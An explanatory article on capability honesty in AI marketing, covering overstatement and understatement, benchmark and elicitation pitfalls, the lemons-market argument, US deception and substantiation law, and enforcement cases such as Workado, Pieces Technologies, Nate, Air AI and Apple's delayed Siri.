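# Capability Honesty: Whether AI Companies Accurately Describe What Their Systems Can and Cannot Do

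## What counts as a capability claim, and why companies misstate capabilities

A capability claim is any statement, name, figure, demonstration or omission that gives an audience an impression of what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can or cannot do. Companies that build or sell AI make these claims in advertisements, launch posts and technical reports, and most customers, investors, regulators and members of the public have no way to check them. Capability honesty concerns whether the claims are accurate, and whether anyone outside the company could find out.

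A company can overstate or understate what its system can do. One common form of overstatement is AI washing, where a firm presents an ordinary product as AI, or a modest AI as a better one. Understatement means claiming or reporting less ability than the system has. This is harmful when the ability is dangerous, such as breaking into computer networks, and the people who would have taken precautions never hear of it.

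### The forms a claim takes

The plainest capability claim is an express statement. Apple, for example, advertised certain features as "Available Now" before it had released them. Protzmann, an attorney at the National Advertising Division (a US self-regulatory body that reviews advertising), gives this example in *AI Washing and the Law*.

An implied claim leaves the audience to draw the conclusion. Companies often describe their models' scores on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, as "PhD-level", and a reader may conclude that the model can do the work of someone with a doctorate. *A natural language interface for everyday life* (Zhang, Blodgett and Markl, 2026) points out that answering exam questions has little to do with completing a PhD. A product name can also imply a capability. Tesla sold driver-assistance software as "Full Self-Driving" while the driver still had to watch the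 road. A demonstration video can do the same without saying anything false. Protzmann describes Google promotional material for its Gemini model that implied smooth real-time performance, which the product may not consistently deliver.

Numbers look like the most honest form of capability claim, and sometimes they are. One vendor told American local governments that its product had "90% response accuracy based on internal testing." The figure appears in a standard questionnaire called the AI FactSheet. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) draws on 39 completed copies of the questionnaire and interviews with 19 vendors and officials. The questionnaire asks for performance levels, but 21 of the 39 copies omitted results entirely, including 18 that mentioned a measure of performance without giving the number.

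### Ability, reliability and conditions

Any capability claim combines three separate matters: whether the system can do the task at all, how reliably it does it, and under what conditions. When a vendor reports a 90% score on an internal test, a buyer doesn't know what the test contained.

If a model solves a certain kind of programming problem in 30% of its attempts, it is true that the model "can solve" such problems. With ten independent attempts and a checker that recognises a correct answer, it succeeds about 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). In a product that allows only one attempt, it fails 70% of the time. A company could publish either 30% or 97% without inventing anything. Which figure matters depends on the decision. A customer who needs a right answer the first time should care about the 30%, while anyone worried about a hacker using the model should care about the 97%, since a hacker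 can keep trying.

Much of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. A model's score depends heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, number of attempts and tuning that testers use to draw out what the model can do. Developers usually publish the scores in a model card, which describes a model's uses, limits and test results, or in a system card, which covers the model together with its safeguards.

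Marketing pages tend to put the conditions in footnotes. Zhang and colleagues studied the websites of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, focusing on models from 2024 and 2025. They found long lists of abilities with no common measure. One ChatGPT page offered help with both finding a non-slip yoga mat and explaining nostalgia to a kindergartener. Meta listed six "capabilities" it had examined in human evaluations of Llama 3: English, reasoning, coding, Hindi, Spanish and Portuguese. Verbs such as "plan" covered tasks ranging from a date night to a research project. Almost every page included sample prompts, as if one good output proved a general ability, and large benchmark tables made the claims look scientifically rigorous.

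The three researchers chose marketing material and did not test whether its claims were true, so their work does not show how often such claims are false. Their interest is political. They argue that this way of talking continues an older habit of treating people as bundles of marketable skills, and that correcting individual claims leaves the habit intact. For the narrower question of honesty, their useful finding is that the claims are vague. "Learn anything", a Google slogan for Gemini 3, has no success criterion, so no test could show that the product fell short of it.

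### Motives in both directions

The obvious reason to overstate capabilities is to increase sales. One vendor told Kuehnert and colleagues that the point of filling in a questionnaire was to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product, since the completed forms go into a public, searchable registry. Investment is another reason, because the largest developers depend on outside capital to train their next models, and investors treat the description of the current model as a forecast of the next one. Recruitment is a third, because researchers like to join whichever company seems to be ahead.

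Competition is another reason companies misstate capabilities. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) links the race between well-funded AI companies to the turnover of benchmarks, as models outgrow established tests and new ones replace them. It attributes the continued overselling more to economic and political motives than to curiosity about what the systems can do. This plausibly explains press releases, but the paper goes too far in claiming that many prominent benchmarks do nothing except mislead the public and shut outsiders out. If the tasks and scoring rule are public, a benchmark score is one of the few capability claims that outsiders can check by rerunning the test. Models also outgrow tests partly because the models improve.

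A company's wording can exaggerate what a system does even when no single sentence is false. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) treats describing AI in human terms as one source of hype, meaning the overinflation of what AI can do. OpenAI's phrase "built-in thinking" is a fair example. An engineer may take it as shorthand for a model that generates intermediate text before it answers, while a customer may take it literally.

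The reasons to understate capabilities are less familiar. Several developers have published safety frameworks, policies that list the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. A model that crosses a threshold triggers safeguards, which cost money and delay the release. A developer therefore has a reason to prefer a result just below the threshold, or a test too weak to show that the model crosses it. Regulation can create the same incentive when more capable models carry more legal duties. Liability is another reason, since a company that has written down that its model can help with an attack will find it harder to tell a court that it didn't know. A detailed account of what a model does well also shows competitors what to match.

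The evidence for these motives is uneven. Kuehnert and colleagues found that legal risk, competitive pressure and uncertainty about how readers would interpret the answers made vendors reluctant to share information. Most of those vendors were small firms selling to cities and counties, and they held back ordinary performance data. The threshold motive is an inference from how safety frameworks work, so it is a reason to check a developer's low result but does not show that any developer has understated its results.

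### Errors without intent

Some false claims come from people who believe them. AI systems perform unevenly across tasks that look alike to a human. A person who can solve hard algebra problems can nearly always solve easy ones, so an audience that sees a system solve a hard problem assumes it can solve the easy ones too, and the employee giving the demonstration may assume the same. A skin-cancer classifier may do well on images from the clinic that supplied its training data and badly on images from another clinic's cameras. A developer who tested it only on the first clinic's images would report the high score in good faith.

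Weak elicitation makes companies more likely to understate what a model can do. If a tester gives a model one plainly worded prompt and no tools, and the model fails, the tester has learned only that this attempt failed. A company that then writes "the model cannot do this" in a system card is claiming more than the test showed, and users with better prompts may disprove the claim within days of release.

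Test questions also leak into training data. Suppose 60 of a benchmark's 200 questions were in a model's training data, along with their answers. If the model recalls those 60 answers and gets half of the other 140 questions right, it scores 130 out of 200, or 65%, even though its success rate on unfamiliar questions is 50%. This can happen by accident, because developers collect enormous quantities of training text from the web, where benchmarks are published.

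The last source of error is haste. An employee sees a remarkable output and posts about it before anyone has checked it, and readers take the post as a company announcement.

Motive and error are hard to separate in practice. Teams are more likely to look for a bug in the test after a disappointing score than after an excellent one, so the published numbers will still drift in the company's favour even if everyone involved is sincere.

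### Why an honest firm may want enforceable rules

Policing such claims may benefit others besides customers and regulators. *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), by the economist George Akerlof, gives a reason to think so. It considers the trade in used cars, where the seller knows whether a car is a bad one (a "lemon") and the buyer does not.

In the lecture notes *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure*, Autor (2004) works through the argument with numbers. A good used car is worth $2,000 to a buyer and a lemon $1,000. Owners will sell for 20% less, or $1,600 and $800 respectively. Buyers cannot tell the cars apart and will pay only the average value. If 40% of the cars are lemons, that average is 0.6 × $2,000 + 0.4 × $1,000 = $1,600, just enough for owners of good cars to sell. If half are lemons, it falls to $1,500. Owners of good cars then keep them, buyers work out that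 only lemons are left, and the price drops to between $800 and $1,000. None of the good cars is sold, even though buyers value each one at $400 more than its owner does.

Akerlof's argument about cars also applies to AI products. A vendor whose product is 90% accurate can say so, but a rival whose product is 60% accurate can advertise the same figure, and a buyer who has been misled before discounts both claims. Akerlof concluded that "dishonest dealings tend to drive honest dealings out of the market", and he counted the loss of that legitimate business as a cost of dishonesty, along with the cheated buyer's loss.

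In Autor's example, a seller can make up to $1,000 extra by passing off a lemon as a good car. If authorities catch one such seller in ten, a fine above $10,000 makes the lie unprofitable. Buyers then have more reason to believe an honest seller, because a liar would expect to lose money by making the same claim.

Autor shows that if proof of quality is free and credible, the best sellers will offer it, buyers will then suspect those who stay silent, the next best will follow, and eventually almost everyone will disclose. Private certification might therefore be enough without a regulator, but only if the proof is credible. A score from a company's own undisclosed test isn't, since any company can publish one. The 21 questionnaires without results suggest that vendors do not yet lose much by staying silent. Proof also costs money. When Autor adds a $5,000 appraisal fee to a similar example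 about paintings, owners of the cheaper ones cannot afford to prove their quality and leave the market. Rules that require expensive testing could do the same to small, honest AI firms, which is a reason to be a little suspicious when the largest companies ask for them.

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental evidence about buyers. Its 330 participants each made 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was genuine. They could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones, or lemons, 15%. Some participants saw an accuracy label for each system, but a third of the lemons also had a high label, much like a product that scores well on a benchmark and fails in use.

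The labels helped a lot when three or six of the ten systems were lemons. When nine were, the gain in earnings was too small to distinguish from chance, largely because only one of the four systems with a high label was good. Even participants who could identify the good system with certainty handed over only 58% of their decisions. Because the researchers set the labels, the experiment cannot show how sellers would behave under a disclosure rule. The results suggest that partly reliable claims are useful in a mostly honest market but nearly worthless in a dishonest one, roughly as Akerlof's argument predicts.

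The argument is weaker where buyers can judge the product for themselves. Someone who pays monthly for a chatbot and uses it every day to draft letters will soon know how well it writes them. The argument is much stronger for a weapons scanner at a school entrance, because the buyer may learn how well it works from a single terrible failure.

### Deception and sales talk in US law

The main US rule against false capability claims is a general ban on deceptive business practices, which is much older than AI products. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency, enforces the ban. The FTC (1983) set out its test for deception in a policy statement addressed to Congress. Under that test, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what the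 consumer buys or does.

Each element is broader than it first appears. "Likely to mislead" does not require proof that anyone was misled. The agency looks at the overall impression, so accurate fine print may not correct a false headline. If a seller targets a particular group, the reasonable consumer is an ordinary member of that group, so claims to doctors are judged by a different standard than claims to the terminally ill. If reasonable people could understand a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is responsible for the false one. The agency presumes that express claims are material, as are claims about safety or whether the product works. No element requires an intent to deceive, so the sincere mistakes described above can also count as deception.

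Sales talk that lawyers call puffery falls outside the test. The FTC generally does not pursue obvious exaggerations that ordinary consumers do not take seriously. Whether a phrase counts as puffery depends on its context. The agency refused to excuse the phrase "electronic miracle" for a television antenna because the grossly exaggerated claims around it would have led buyers to believe the device really was superior.

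OpenAI's description of GPT-5 as "our smartest, fastest, most useful model yet" is probably mostly puffery, although "fastest" can be tested. Its promise of "expert-level intelligence" is harder to classify, particularly if the reader plans to ask a medical question. A stated accuracy rate is a factual claim, and the seller must have evidence for it when making it, a duty known as substantiation. A company that publishes a number therefore takes on a legal risk that a vaguer competitor avoids. This is consistent with the vendor reluctance that Kuehnert and colleagues heard about.

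The same rules apply to AI products. Sayyed (2026), in comments to the FTC published by the think tank TechFreedom, cites the agency's recent actions over claims about AI performance by DoNotPay, IntelliVision, Evolv Technologies and Workado. In July 2026 the FTC (2026) sought comment on a proposed policy statement that would extend the idea of an implied claim. According to a passage quoted in the law firm Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, consumers reasonably expect AI systems to aim at truthful and accurate outputs. A company that secretly steered its system towards some other goal could then be deceiving its customers even if it had never explicitly promised accuracy.

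Because the test protects consumers, it is of limited use against understatement. A developer that plays down its model's hacking skill may mislead a regulator or the owners of the networks at risk, while its customers get everything they thought they were buying.

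## Advertised accuracy figures: Workado and similar cases

An accuracy figure is one of the easier capability claims for a regulator to check, and the FTC's case against Workado is an example. Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, advertised software that it said could tell AI-written text from human writing with 98% accuracy.

### Where the 98% came from

Workado sold tools for producing marketing copy. Its AI Content Detector coloured each sentence of a text red, orange or green by how likely it was that a machine had written it. A limited version was free, and from September 2023 to August 2024 the company also sold unlimited use for $49 a month. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado said on its website that the detector was 98% or 98.3% accurate on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard. The company also said there that the detector had been trained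 on blog posts, essays and Wikipedia entries.

Two Norwegian students, not Workado, built the underlying model for a bachelor's thesis on detecting machine-written academic text. They then posted it on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The training data contained no blog posts, Wikipedia entries, or text from Claude, Bard or GPT-4.

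The students, Sivesind and Winje, also ran the tests. Their paper, *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, reports 98.2% accuracy for this type of detector on research abstracts, close to the number Workado advertised. It also reports that on non-academic text the model's best accuracy was 74.5%, and that it recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. Workado did no testing of its own. It used the result for abstracts to sell a product for checking marketing copy.

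The FTC has described the 53% figure in two ways. In the complaint, it is the share of AI-written, non-academic texts that the model caught. In an April 2025 press release, the FTC called it the "accuracy rate on general-purpose content" and credited it to "independent testing", and one of its officials said the product "did no better than a coin toss." The testers were independent of Workado, but they were the model's own developers. A detector that catches 53% of AI texts is not necessarily 53% accurate, because accuracy also depends on how many human texts it wrongly flags. A coin toss would flag half of them. If the 74.5% and the 53.2% come from the same test, and half the texts in it were AI-written, then the model correctly cleared about 96% of the human ones (2 × 74.5 − 53.2 = 95.8). Its main fault on ordinary text would then be missing AI writing, and false accusations would be fairly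 rare. The FTC blurred the difference between detection rate and accuracy in a case about a misleading accuracy figure, although 74.5% is still far below 98%.

### Why missing evidence is enough

The FTC charged Workado with making a claim that was false or misleading, "or was not substantiated" when the company made it. The last ground, a breach of the duty of substantiation, can be enough by itself to decide a case.

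The reasoning is that when a seller states a measurable fact about a product, buyers assume the seller has a reasonable basis for it. If there is no such basis, the advertisement has misled them about that, however the product performs. Suppose a company advertises 95% accuracy without testing anything, and a university later tests the product and finds exactly 95%. The company still broke the rule when it published the claim, because it had no reasonable basis for the figure at the time.

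This makes the seller, who chose the number and knows the product, responsible for testing. It also means the regulator doesn't have to measure every product, which matters with AI because a vendor can replace the model before anyone outside has finished testing it. The FTC used the same approach against DoNotPay, which sold a chatbot as "the world's first robot lawyer". Arnold & Porter's *FTC Unveils Expanded Crackdown on AI Abuses* (2024) reports the agency's allegation that DoNotPay never tested the quality and accuracy of most of the legal abilities it advertised. On that theory, the FTC didn't have to work out how often the chatbot got the law wrong. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence, according to Akin Gump's *FTC Announces Five Cases Involving Deceptive AI Practices*.

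How much evidence a company needs is less clear. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), a note for the law firm's clients, describes the standard for AI performance claims as still developing. The best guide so far is the FTC's *Decision and Order* of 21 August 2025, which settled the Workado case. Under the order, Workado may not make any claim about how well its products detect AI content unless it holds "competent and reliable evidence". That means tests or other expert evidence that qualified people have produced objectively, using methods their profession accepts as reliable. Workado must hold this evidence each time it makes the claim, so a test on text from last year's chatbots may not support the same claim this year.

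The order also lists the records that Workado must keep, and the list reads much like a short course in evaluating a classifier. It covers:

- the test data and where they came from
- the steps the company took to keep training data out of the test
- the reasons for thinking that the test data resemble what customers will submit
- the statistical analysis, including a table of right and wrong answers for each class of text

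Workado's 98% would have failed on the third item, since its customers were not submitting research abstracts.

Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations. It had to email its subscribers about the settlement, and it must send the FTC sworn compliance reports for several years. The order lasts 20 years and includes no fine or refunds, but each later violation could cost Workado up to $53,088.

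Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to make Workado submit its detector to independent testing. The second group also wanted the company to publish the detector's performance on its website. The FTC declined, saying that the ban on unsupported claims and the duty to keep evidence were sufficient. A few months earlier, the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) had described a duty to post a statement of the evidence online within a day of making a claim. The final order contains no such duty, so the FTC can inspect Workado's files, but the order gives customers no way to see the evidence behind future accuracy figures.

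### False accusations behind a high accuracy figure

Even a well-supported accuracy figure can mislead, because it combines two kinds of error: missing AI-written text and flagging human writing as AI-written. The share of flags that are false depends heavily on how much of the text being checked is AI-written.

Sivesind and Winje's results on research abstracts, where this type of detector did well, show the effect. The detector caught 99.7% of the AI-written abstracts, and 96.8% of the abstracts it flagged were AI-written. If half the test set was AI-written, it must have wrongly flagged about 3.3% of the human abstracts.

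Suppose a university runs this detector on 1,000 student abstracts, 20 of which are AI-written. The detector flags all 20, along with 3.3% of the 980 human-written abstracts, or about 32. So about 32 of the 52 flagged students did nothing wrong. The table shows the same calculation for larger shares of AI-written work.

| AI-written, out of 1,000 | AI-written and flagged | Human-written and flagged | Share of flags that are wrong | Accuracy |
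|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 499 | 16 | 3% | 98% |
| 100 | 100 | 30 | 23% | 97% |
| 20 | 20 | 32 | 62% | 97% |

Accuracy barely changes from the top row to the bottom, while the share of accusations that are false rises from 3% to 62%. In the last row, a program that labeled every abstract human would be more accurate. It would score 98%, because 980 of the 1,000 abstracts are human, but it would not detect any AI-written abstracts.

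A buyer therefore needs both error rates, which a single figure such as "98% accurate" doesn't provide, and a rough idea of how common AI writing is among the texts to be checked. Which error matters more depends on the buyer. A marketer who wants to know whether other people's detectors will catch her AI-written copy is worse off when the tool misses it. A student has more to fear from a false alarm, and the FTC mentioned students wrongly accused of cheating when it explained why these tools matter.

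### Pieces Technologies and very small error rates

Claims of very rare errors have a different weakness, which is that they take a lot of checking to support. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of patients' conditions from hospital records. It advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. A hallucination is a false statement that an AI system presents as fact. Both limits equal 1 in 100,000.

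Four major Texas hospitals relied on Pieces' accuracy claims when they gave the company their patients' data, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024). The state's attorney general investigated, alleged that the figures were "likely inaccurate", and settled with Pieces in September 2024.

To support the claimed rate of 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence, reviewers would have needed to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe errors. If severe errors occur at a rate *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* summaries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Ruling out a rate as high as *p* with 95% confidence requires that chance to be 5% or less. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* ≈ 3/*p*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

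To support its advertised rate, Pieces would have needed about 300,000 checked summaries with no severe errors, or about 474,000 if the reviewers had found one. At five minutes per summary, 300,000 checks would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work for one person. A company that checked 10,000 summaries and found nothing wrong could claim a rate below 3 in 10,000, a limit thirty times higher than the advertised one.

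The calculation also favors the company by assuming that reviewers notice every severe error. If they miss half, the required number doubles to 600,000. The error rate also depends on what the company counts as "severe" and whether it counts errors per summary or per statement. If a summary contains 20 factual statements, 1 error per 100,000 statements is about 1 per 5,000 summaries. Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries by the time of the settlement, so even at 1 severe error per 100,000 summaries, there could have been about 54.

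According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, the settlement requires Pieces to either disclose clearly what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them. Even an optional audit is closer to independent evaluation than anything the FTC required of Workado.

Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024) notes that Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Pieces told reporters that the agreement was not a financial settlement, according to Healthcare Dive. In a statement to the HIPAA Journal, the company "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and stands by its hallucination rate. The agreement runs for five years, but the company can ask the state to rescind it after one year. No court examined the figure, so the true rate remains in dispute. The rule of three can't settle the dispute, since it only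 gives the sample size a careful company would have wanted before publishing the claim.

### False figures told to investors

Workado and Pieces each had some basis for their numbers, or at least said they did. The government alleges that the figure at issue in its prosecution of Albert Saniger had almost no basis. Saniger founded Nate, a New York company that promised its shopping app would complete purchases on any retailer's website with one tap. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US investor-protection law, sued him in April 2025, and federal prosecutors charged him with fraud at the same time.

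According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), an employee of a venture capital fund asked in February 2020 how often a human had to step in to complete an order. Saniger replied that automation succeeded in "93% to 97%" of cases, and in more than 99% on the sites that Nate's customers used most. The SEC alleges that contract workers, mostly in the Philippines, were completing virtually every order by hand. The fund invested $4 million a few weeks later. In June 2021, as Nate was closing a second funding round of about $34 million, an employee messaged Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero". Investors put in a total of more than $42 million and lost nearly all of it.

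The fund's employee had also tried the app before investing, and the purchase went through, but this was weak evidence of automation. Saniger allegedly kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors whose orders they should complete quickly. A trial purchase shows only whether the shoes arrive, which they would also do if a worker in Manila typed in the address. The difference may hardly matter to a shopper, but it was central to the investment, because software can handle a million more orders cheaply and a call centre can't. Checking Nate's internal dashboard, which displayed the automation rate, would have settled the question. The Justice Department's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* alleges that Saniger restricted access to it and told staff that the data were a trade secret.

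To prove criminal fraud, prosecutors have to show that Saniger meant to deceive, and a missing test is not enough. This is why the message and the dashboard matter so much to their case. The possible penalties are also heavier, up to 20 years in prison on each of two counts.

Saniger pleaded not guilty, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (December 2025), and is free on a $250,000 bond. Both cases were still at an early stage in mid-2026. The criminal court had set a September deadline for pretrial motions and a status conference for 5 November 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test*. The law firm calls this the first case over AI claims to investors that is heading for trial instead of a settlement.

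Earlier cases left the limits of the law vague because the defendants settled. In 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid $225,000 and $175,000 after the SEC found that they had claimed AI abilities they did not have. Neither admitted the findings. The former head of Kubient, an advertising company, went to prison for a year and a day, but his criminal case centred on accounting fraud. In its civil suit, the SEC alleged that he had also advertised a fraud detector as preventing "approximately 300% more" ad fraud than rival products, without data to support the figure.

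### Air AI and the money that was left

Air AI, which sold business coaching and a telephone agent sometimes called Odin to small businesses and entrepreneurs, advertised abilities rather than an accuracy percentage. It promised long phone conversations that sounded human, "infinite memory, perfect recall", and actions across more than 5,000 applications, without the trouble of managing staff. In August 2025 the FTC alleged that the agent often could not place a call, book an appointment or take down an email address. Buyers had to write out answers in advance for every question a caller might ask. Some reportedly lost as much as $250,000 (DLA Piper, *FTC's latest AI-washing case*, 2025).

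These claims were specific enough to test without a benchmark. A buyer would find out within a day whether the agent could take down an email address, but only after paying.

The case ended in March 2026 with an $18 million judgment and an order banning the defendants from selling business opportunities. The FTC suspended most of the judgment because the company and its operators could not pay, and required $50,000 for customer relief. The suspension depends on the sworn financial statements the defendants gave the agency, as Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Trade Commission filed stipulated order for injunction against Air AI Technologies* (2026) explains.

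Autor's used-car example implies that $50,000 is far too little to deter anyone. Air AI took in millions of dollars, according to the FTC, so its claims would have been profitable even if the agency caught every offender. The agency cannot collect money that a company has already spent, so any fine has limited effect on small firms. The ban on selling business opportunities probably hurts these defendants more than the payment does.

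### How the FTC's position has changed

The DoNotPay case was one of five that the FTC announced together in September 2024 as Operation AI Comply. Another was against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce many customer reviews. The FTC complained that customers could use the tool to post fake reviews. It did not accuse Rytr of exaggerating what the tool could do.

In December 2025, under new leadership, the agency reopened that case and set the order aside, having concluded that the original complaint did not establish a violation and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. The agency retreated from holding toolmakers responsible for misuse, but it did not change companies' duty to substantiate their claims. The same leadership had finalised the Workado order four months earlier by a vote of 3 to 0.

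Enforcement against exaggerated claims has continued. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, counts more than a dozen FTC cases linked to AI washing in 2025. DLA Piper had counted only four by late August of that year, so the two law firms probably define the category differently. According to Fleischaker, many of the FTC's most recent cases concern claims made to other businesses, and the agency has charged suppliers who gave resellers deceptive sales material to pass on. Unlike Rytr, which provided a tool that some customers could misuse, these suppliers provided the false claims themselves.

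In its July 2026 proposal on companies that secretly steer their AI systems, the FTC is mainly concerned with steering for ideological ends, a less familiar subject for the agency. The proposal follows a December 2025 executive order in which President Trump told the agency to address state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs". The FTC cites Colorado's AI law as an example and asserts that federal rules override it where the two conflict.

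Part of this extends the older cases naturally. If a company sold a shopping assistant as neutral but secretly tuned it to recommend the company's own products, customers would be paying for something they did not get, and they could hardly detect it themselves. Disclosure would be a sensible remedy.

The ideological cases are much harder. Workado's 98% was defined as the share of texts the detector classified correctly, so anyone with a suitable set of texts could check it. No comparable test exists for whether an answer about immigration or policing has been distorted. Developers also routinely adjust their models, for instance to refuse dangerous requests or avoid insulting people, and the FTC would need a way to separate those choices from ideological ones. Having a government agency draw that line raises a free-speech problem. The claim about state law is also open to doubt, because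 a policy statement sets out how an agency reads a statute and does not bind the courts.

Both sitting FTC commissioners voted to publish the proposal, which was still not final when the comment period closed on 31 July 2026.

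## Features and product names: Apple's Siri and Tesla's driver assistance

Most companies describe their AI with lists of features, videos and product names, and publish no accuracy figures. These claims should be easier to check than Workado's 98%, because a feature is either present or absent. But buyers usually find out only after they have paid, as Air AI's customers did. Between June 2024 and March 2025, Apple sold about 37 million iPhones in the United States that were supposed to get a much more capable Siri, and none of them had it. Tesla's misleading claim was the product name "Full Self-Driving".

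### The Siri that Apple advertised

Apple announced a new version of Siri, its voice assistant, at its developer conference in June 2024. It was part of Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for the company's phones, tablets and computers. The new Siri was supposed to understand what was on the screen, use information stored on the device, and carry out tasks involving several apps. On its website, Apple gave the example of a user saying "Send the email I drafted to April and Lilly". Siri would identify the email and the app it was in.

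Apple promoted this version of Siri heavily when the iPhone 16 went on sale in September 2024, and one video showed the actor Bella Ramsey using it. Apple pulled the advertisements after they had run for several months, according to MacRumors' *Apple to Pay $250 Million to Settle Class Action* (2026). Apple announced an indefinite delay on 7 March 2025, according to MacTech's *Apple to pay $250 million to settle class action lawsuit* (2026).

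The rest of Apple Intelligence was also late, but only by months. *Apple Intelligence* (2025), the National Advertising Division's decision on the advertisements, gives the dates. The iPhone 16 had none of the new AI software at launch. Apple released the first features on 28 October 2024, the image tools and ChatGPT integration on 11 December, and Priority Notifications, which puts the most important alerts at the top, on 31 March 2025.

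### Why the footnote did not cure the headline

The advertising industry set up the National Advertising Division in 1971. It can recommend that a company change an advertisement but cannot fine anyone. The division opened the Apple case on its own initiative and decided it on 10 April 2025. It had to decide how an ordinary reader would understand Apple's web page. It didn't need to test any software, since nobody disputed the release dates.

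Apple put the words "Apple Intelligence. Available Now." at the top of the page, above descriptions of the individual features. The division concluded that readers would take the headline to cover all of those features, including the new Siri. Apple replied that it had told readers otherwise, citing a footnote near the claims that led to small print at the bottom of the page, which read "Some features will become available in software updates in the coming months." Apple also cited its press releases and a support page that listed the features released so far.

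The division rejected this defence, partly because the small print was far from the claims and the advertisement did not link to the press releases or support page, which were elsewhere on the website.

The other objection was that the footnote contradicted the headline. A disclosure can add a detail to a claim, such as which languages a feature works in, but it cannot make a false claim acceptable. Printing the footnote in large type would not have removed the contradiction. The division requires any limit on availability to be part of the main claim, so "Some features available now" would probably have passed. The FTC's deception test leads to much the same result because it is based on the overall impression.

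Apple later added a bold line under each Siri feature, saying it was "in development and will be available with a future software update." The division accepted this. The wording is honest but gives no date, so nobody could show it to be wrong unless Apple abandoned the feature. Someone who bought a phone in April 2025 could see that the new Siri was missing, but could not have known that Apple would take more than another year to deliver it.

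A promise about a future feature can be dishonest when a company makes it. The division requires the company to have support for the claim at that time, just as the FTC requires substantiation for an accuracy figure. For a release date, that support would naturally be a realistic development schedule and a working prototype. Neither the division nor a court has decided whether Apple had those in 2024. The division could have examined this question by reviewing the commercial "More Personal Siri", which showed the assistant in use. Apple permanently withdrew the commercial during the inquiry, and the division closed that part of the case without judging it.

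Apple said that it disagreed with the findings about features it had since released, but that it would follow the recommendations.

### The $250 million settlement

Peter Landsheft, an iPhone buyer, sued Apple on 19 March 2025, less than two weeks after the company announced the delay. Seven similar suits joined his. Loeb & Loeb's *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* points out that the buyers' lawyers later quoted the division's findings in their complaint. The law firm warns its clients that anything a company concedes to the division may now appear in a federal lawsuit, even though the division's decisions are not binding.

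The two sides reached a deal in December 2025 and filed the terms in May 2026. Apple will pay $250 million. It admits no wrongdoing and maintains that it acted in good faith, according to Daring Fireball's *Apple Settles Class Action Lawsuit Over AI Features That Were Advertised* (2026). In a statement reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Some iPhone owners could get up to $95 payment*, the company said the dispute was about "the availability of two additional features".

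The settlement covers every iPhone 16 model, the iPhone 15 Pro and the iPhone 15 Pro Max, if the buyer lives in the United States and bought the phone there between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025. Judge Noël Wise provisionally approved it on 17 July 2026. Five plaintiffs had objected that it treated buyers alike even though their losses were very different. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), Wise answered that the Siri features were worth the same on every eligible phone. Under the order, approval is not a finding that Apple did anything wrong.

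As of 7 December 2026, buyers had two weeks left to file a claim, according to *What is the Apple Siri settlement?* (Lake, 2026). The judge will hold the final hearing on 24 February 2027. If she approves the settlement, payments will go out 60 days after it takes effect, or later if someone appeals.

Apple sold 37,078,131 eligible phones, so $250 million comes to $6.74 per phone. But in November 2026 the buyers' lawyers told the court that people who claim will probably receive at least $61.06 per phone, which is possible only if few buyers claim.

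Clarkson Law Firm's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Approval* (2026) gives the figures needed to calculate how few claims the fund can cover. The lawyers intend to ask for up to $70 million in fees and $600,000 in expenses. Running the settlement will cost about $5.4 million, and the named plaintiffs will share $130,000. That leaves about $173.8 million for buyers. Dividing this by the payment per phone gives the number of claims.

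| Payment per phone | Claims the fund can cover | Share of eligible phones |
|---|---|---|
| $25 (the starting figure) | 6.95 million | 19% |
| $61.06 | 2.85 million | 7.7% |
| $95 (the cap) | 1.83 million | 4.9% |

If the payment is at least $61.06, buyers will have claimed for no more than about one phone in thirteen, and the settlement will pay nothing for the rest. Lake cites similar estimates from TidBITS, a newsletter about Apple, for the $25 and $95 payments.

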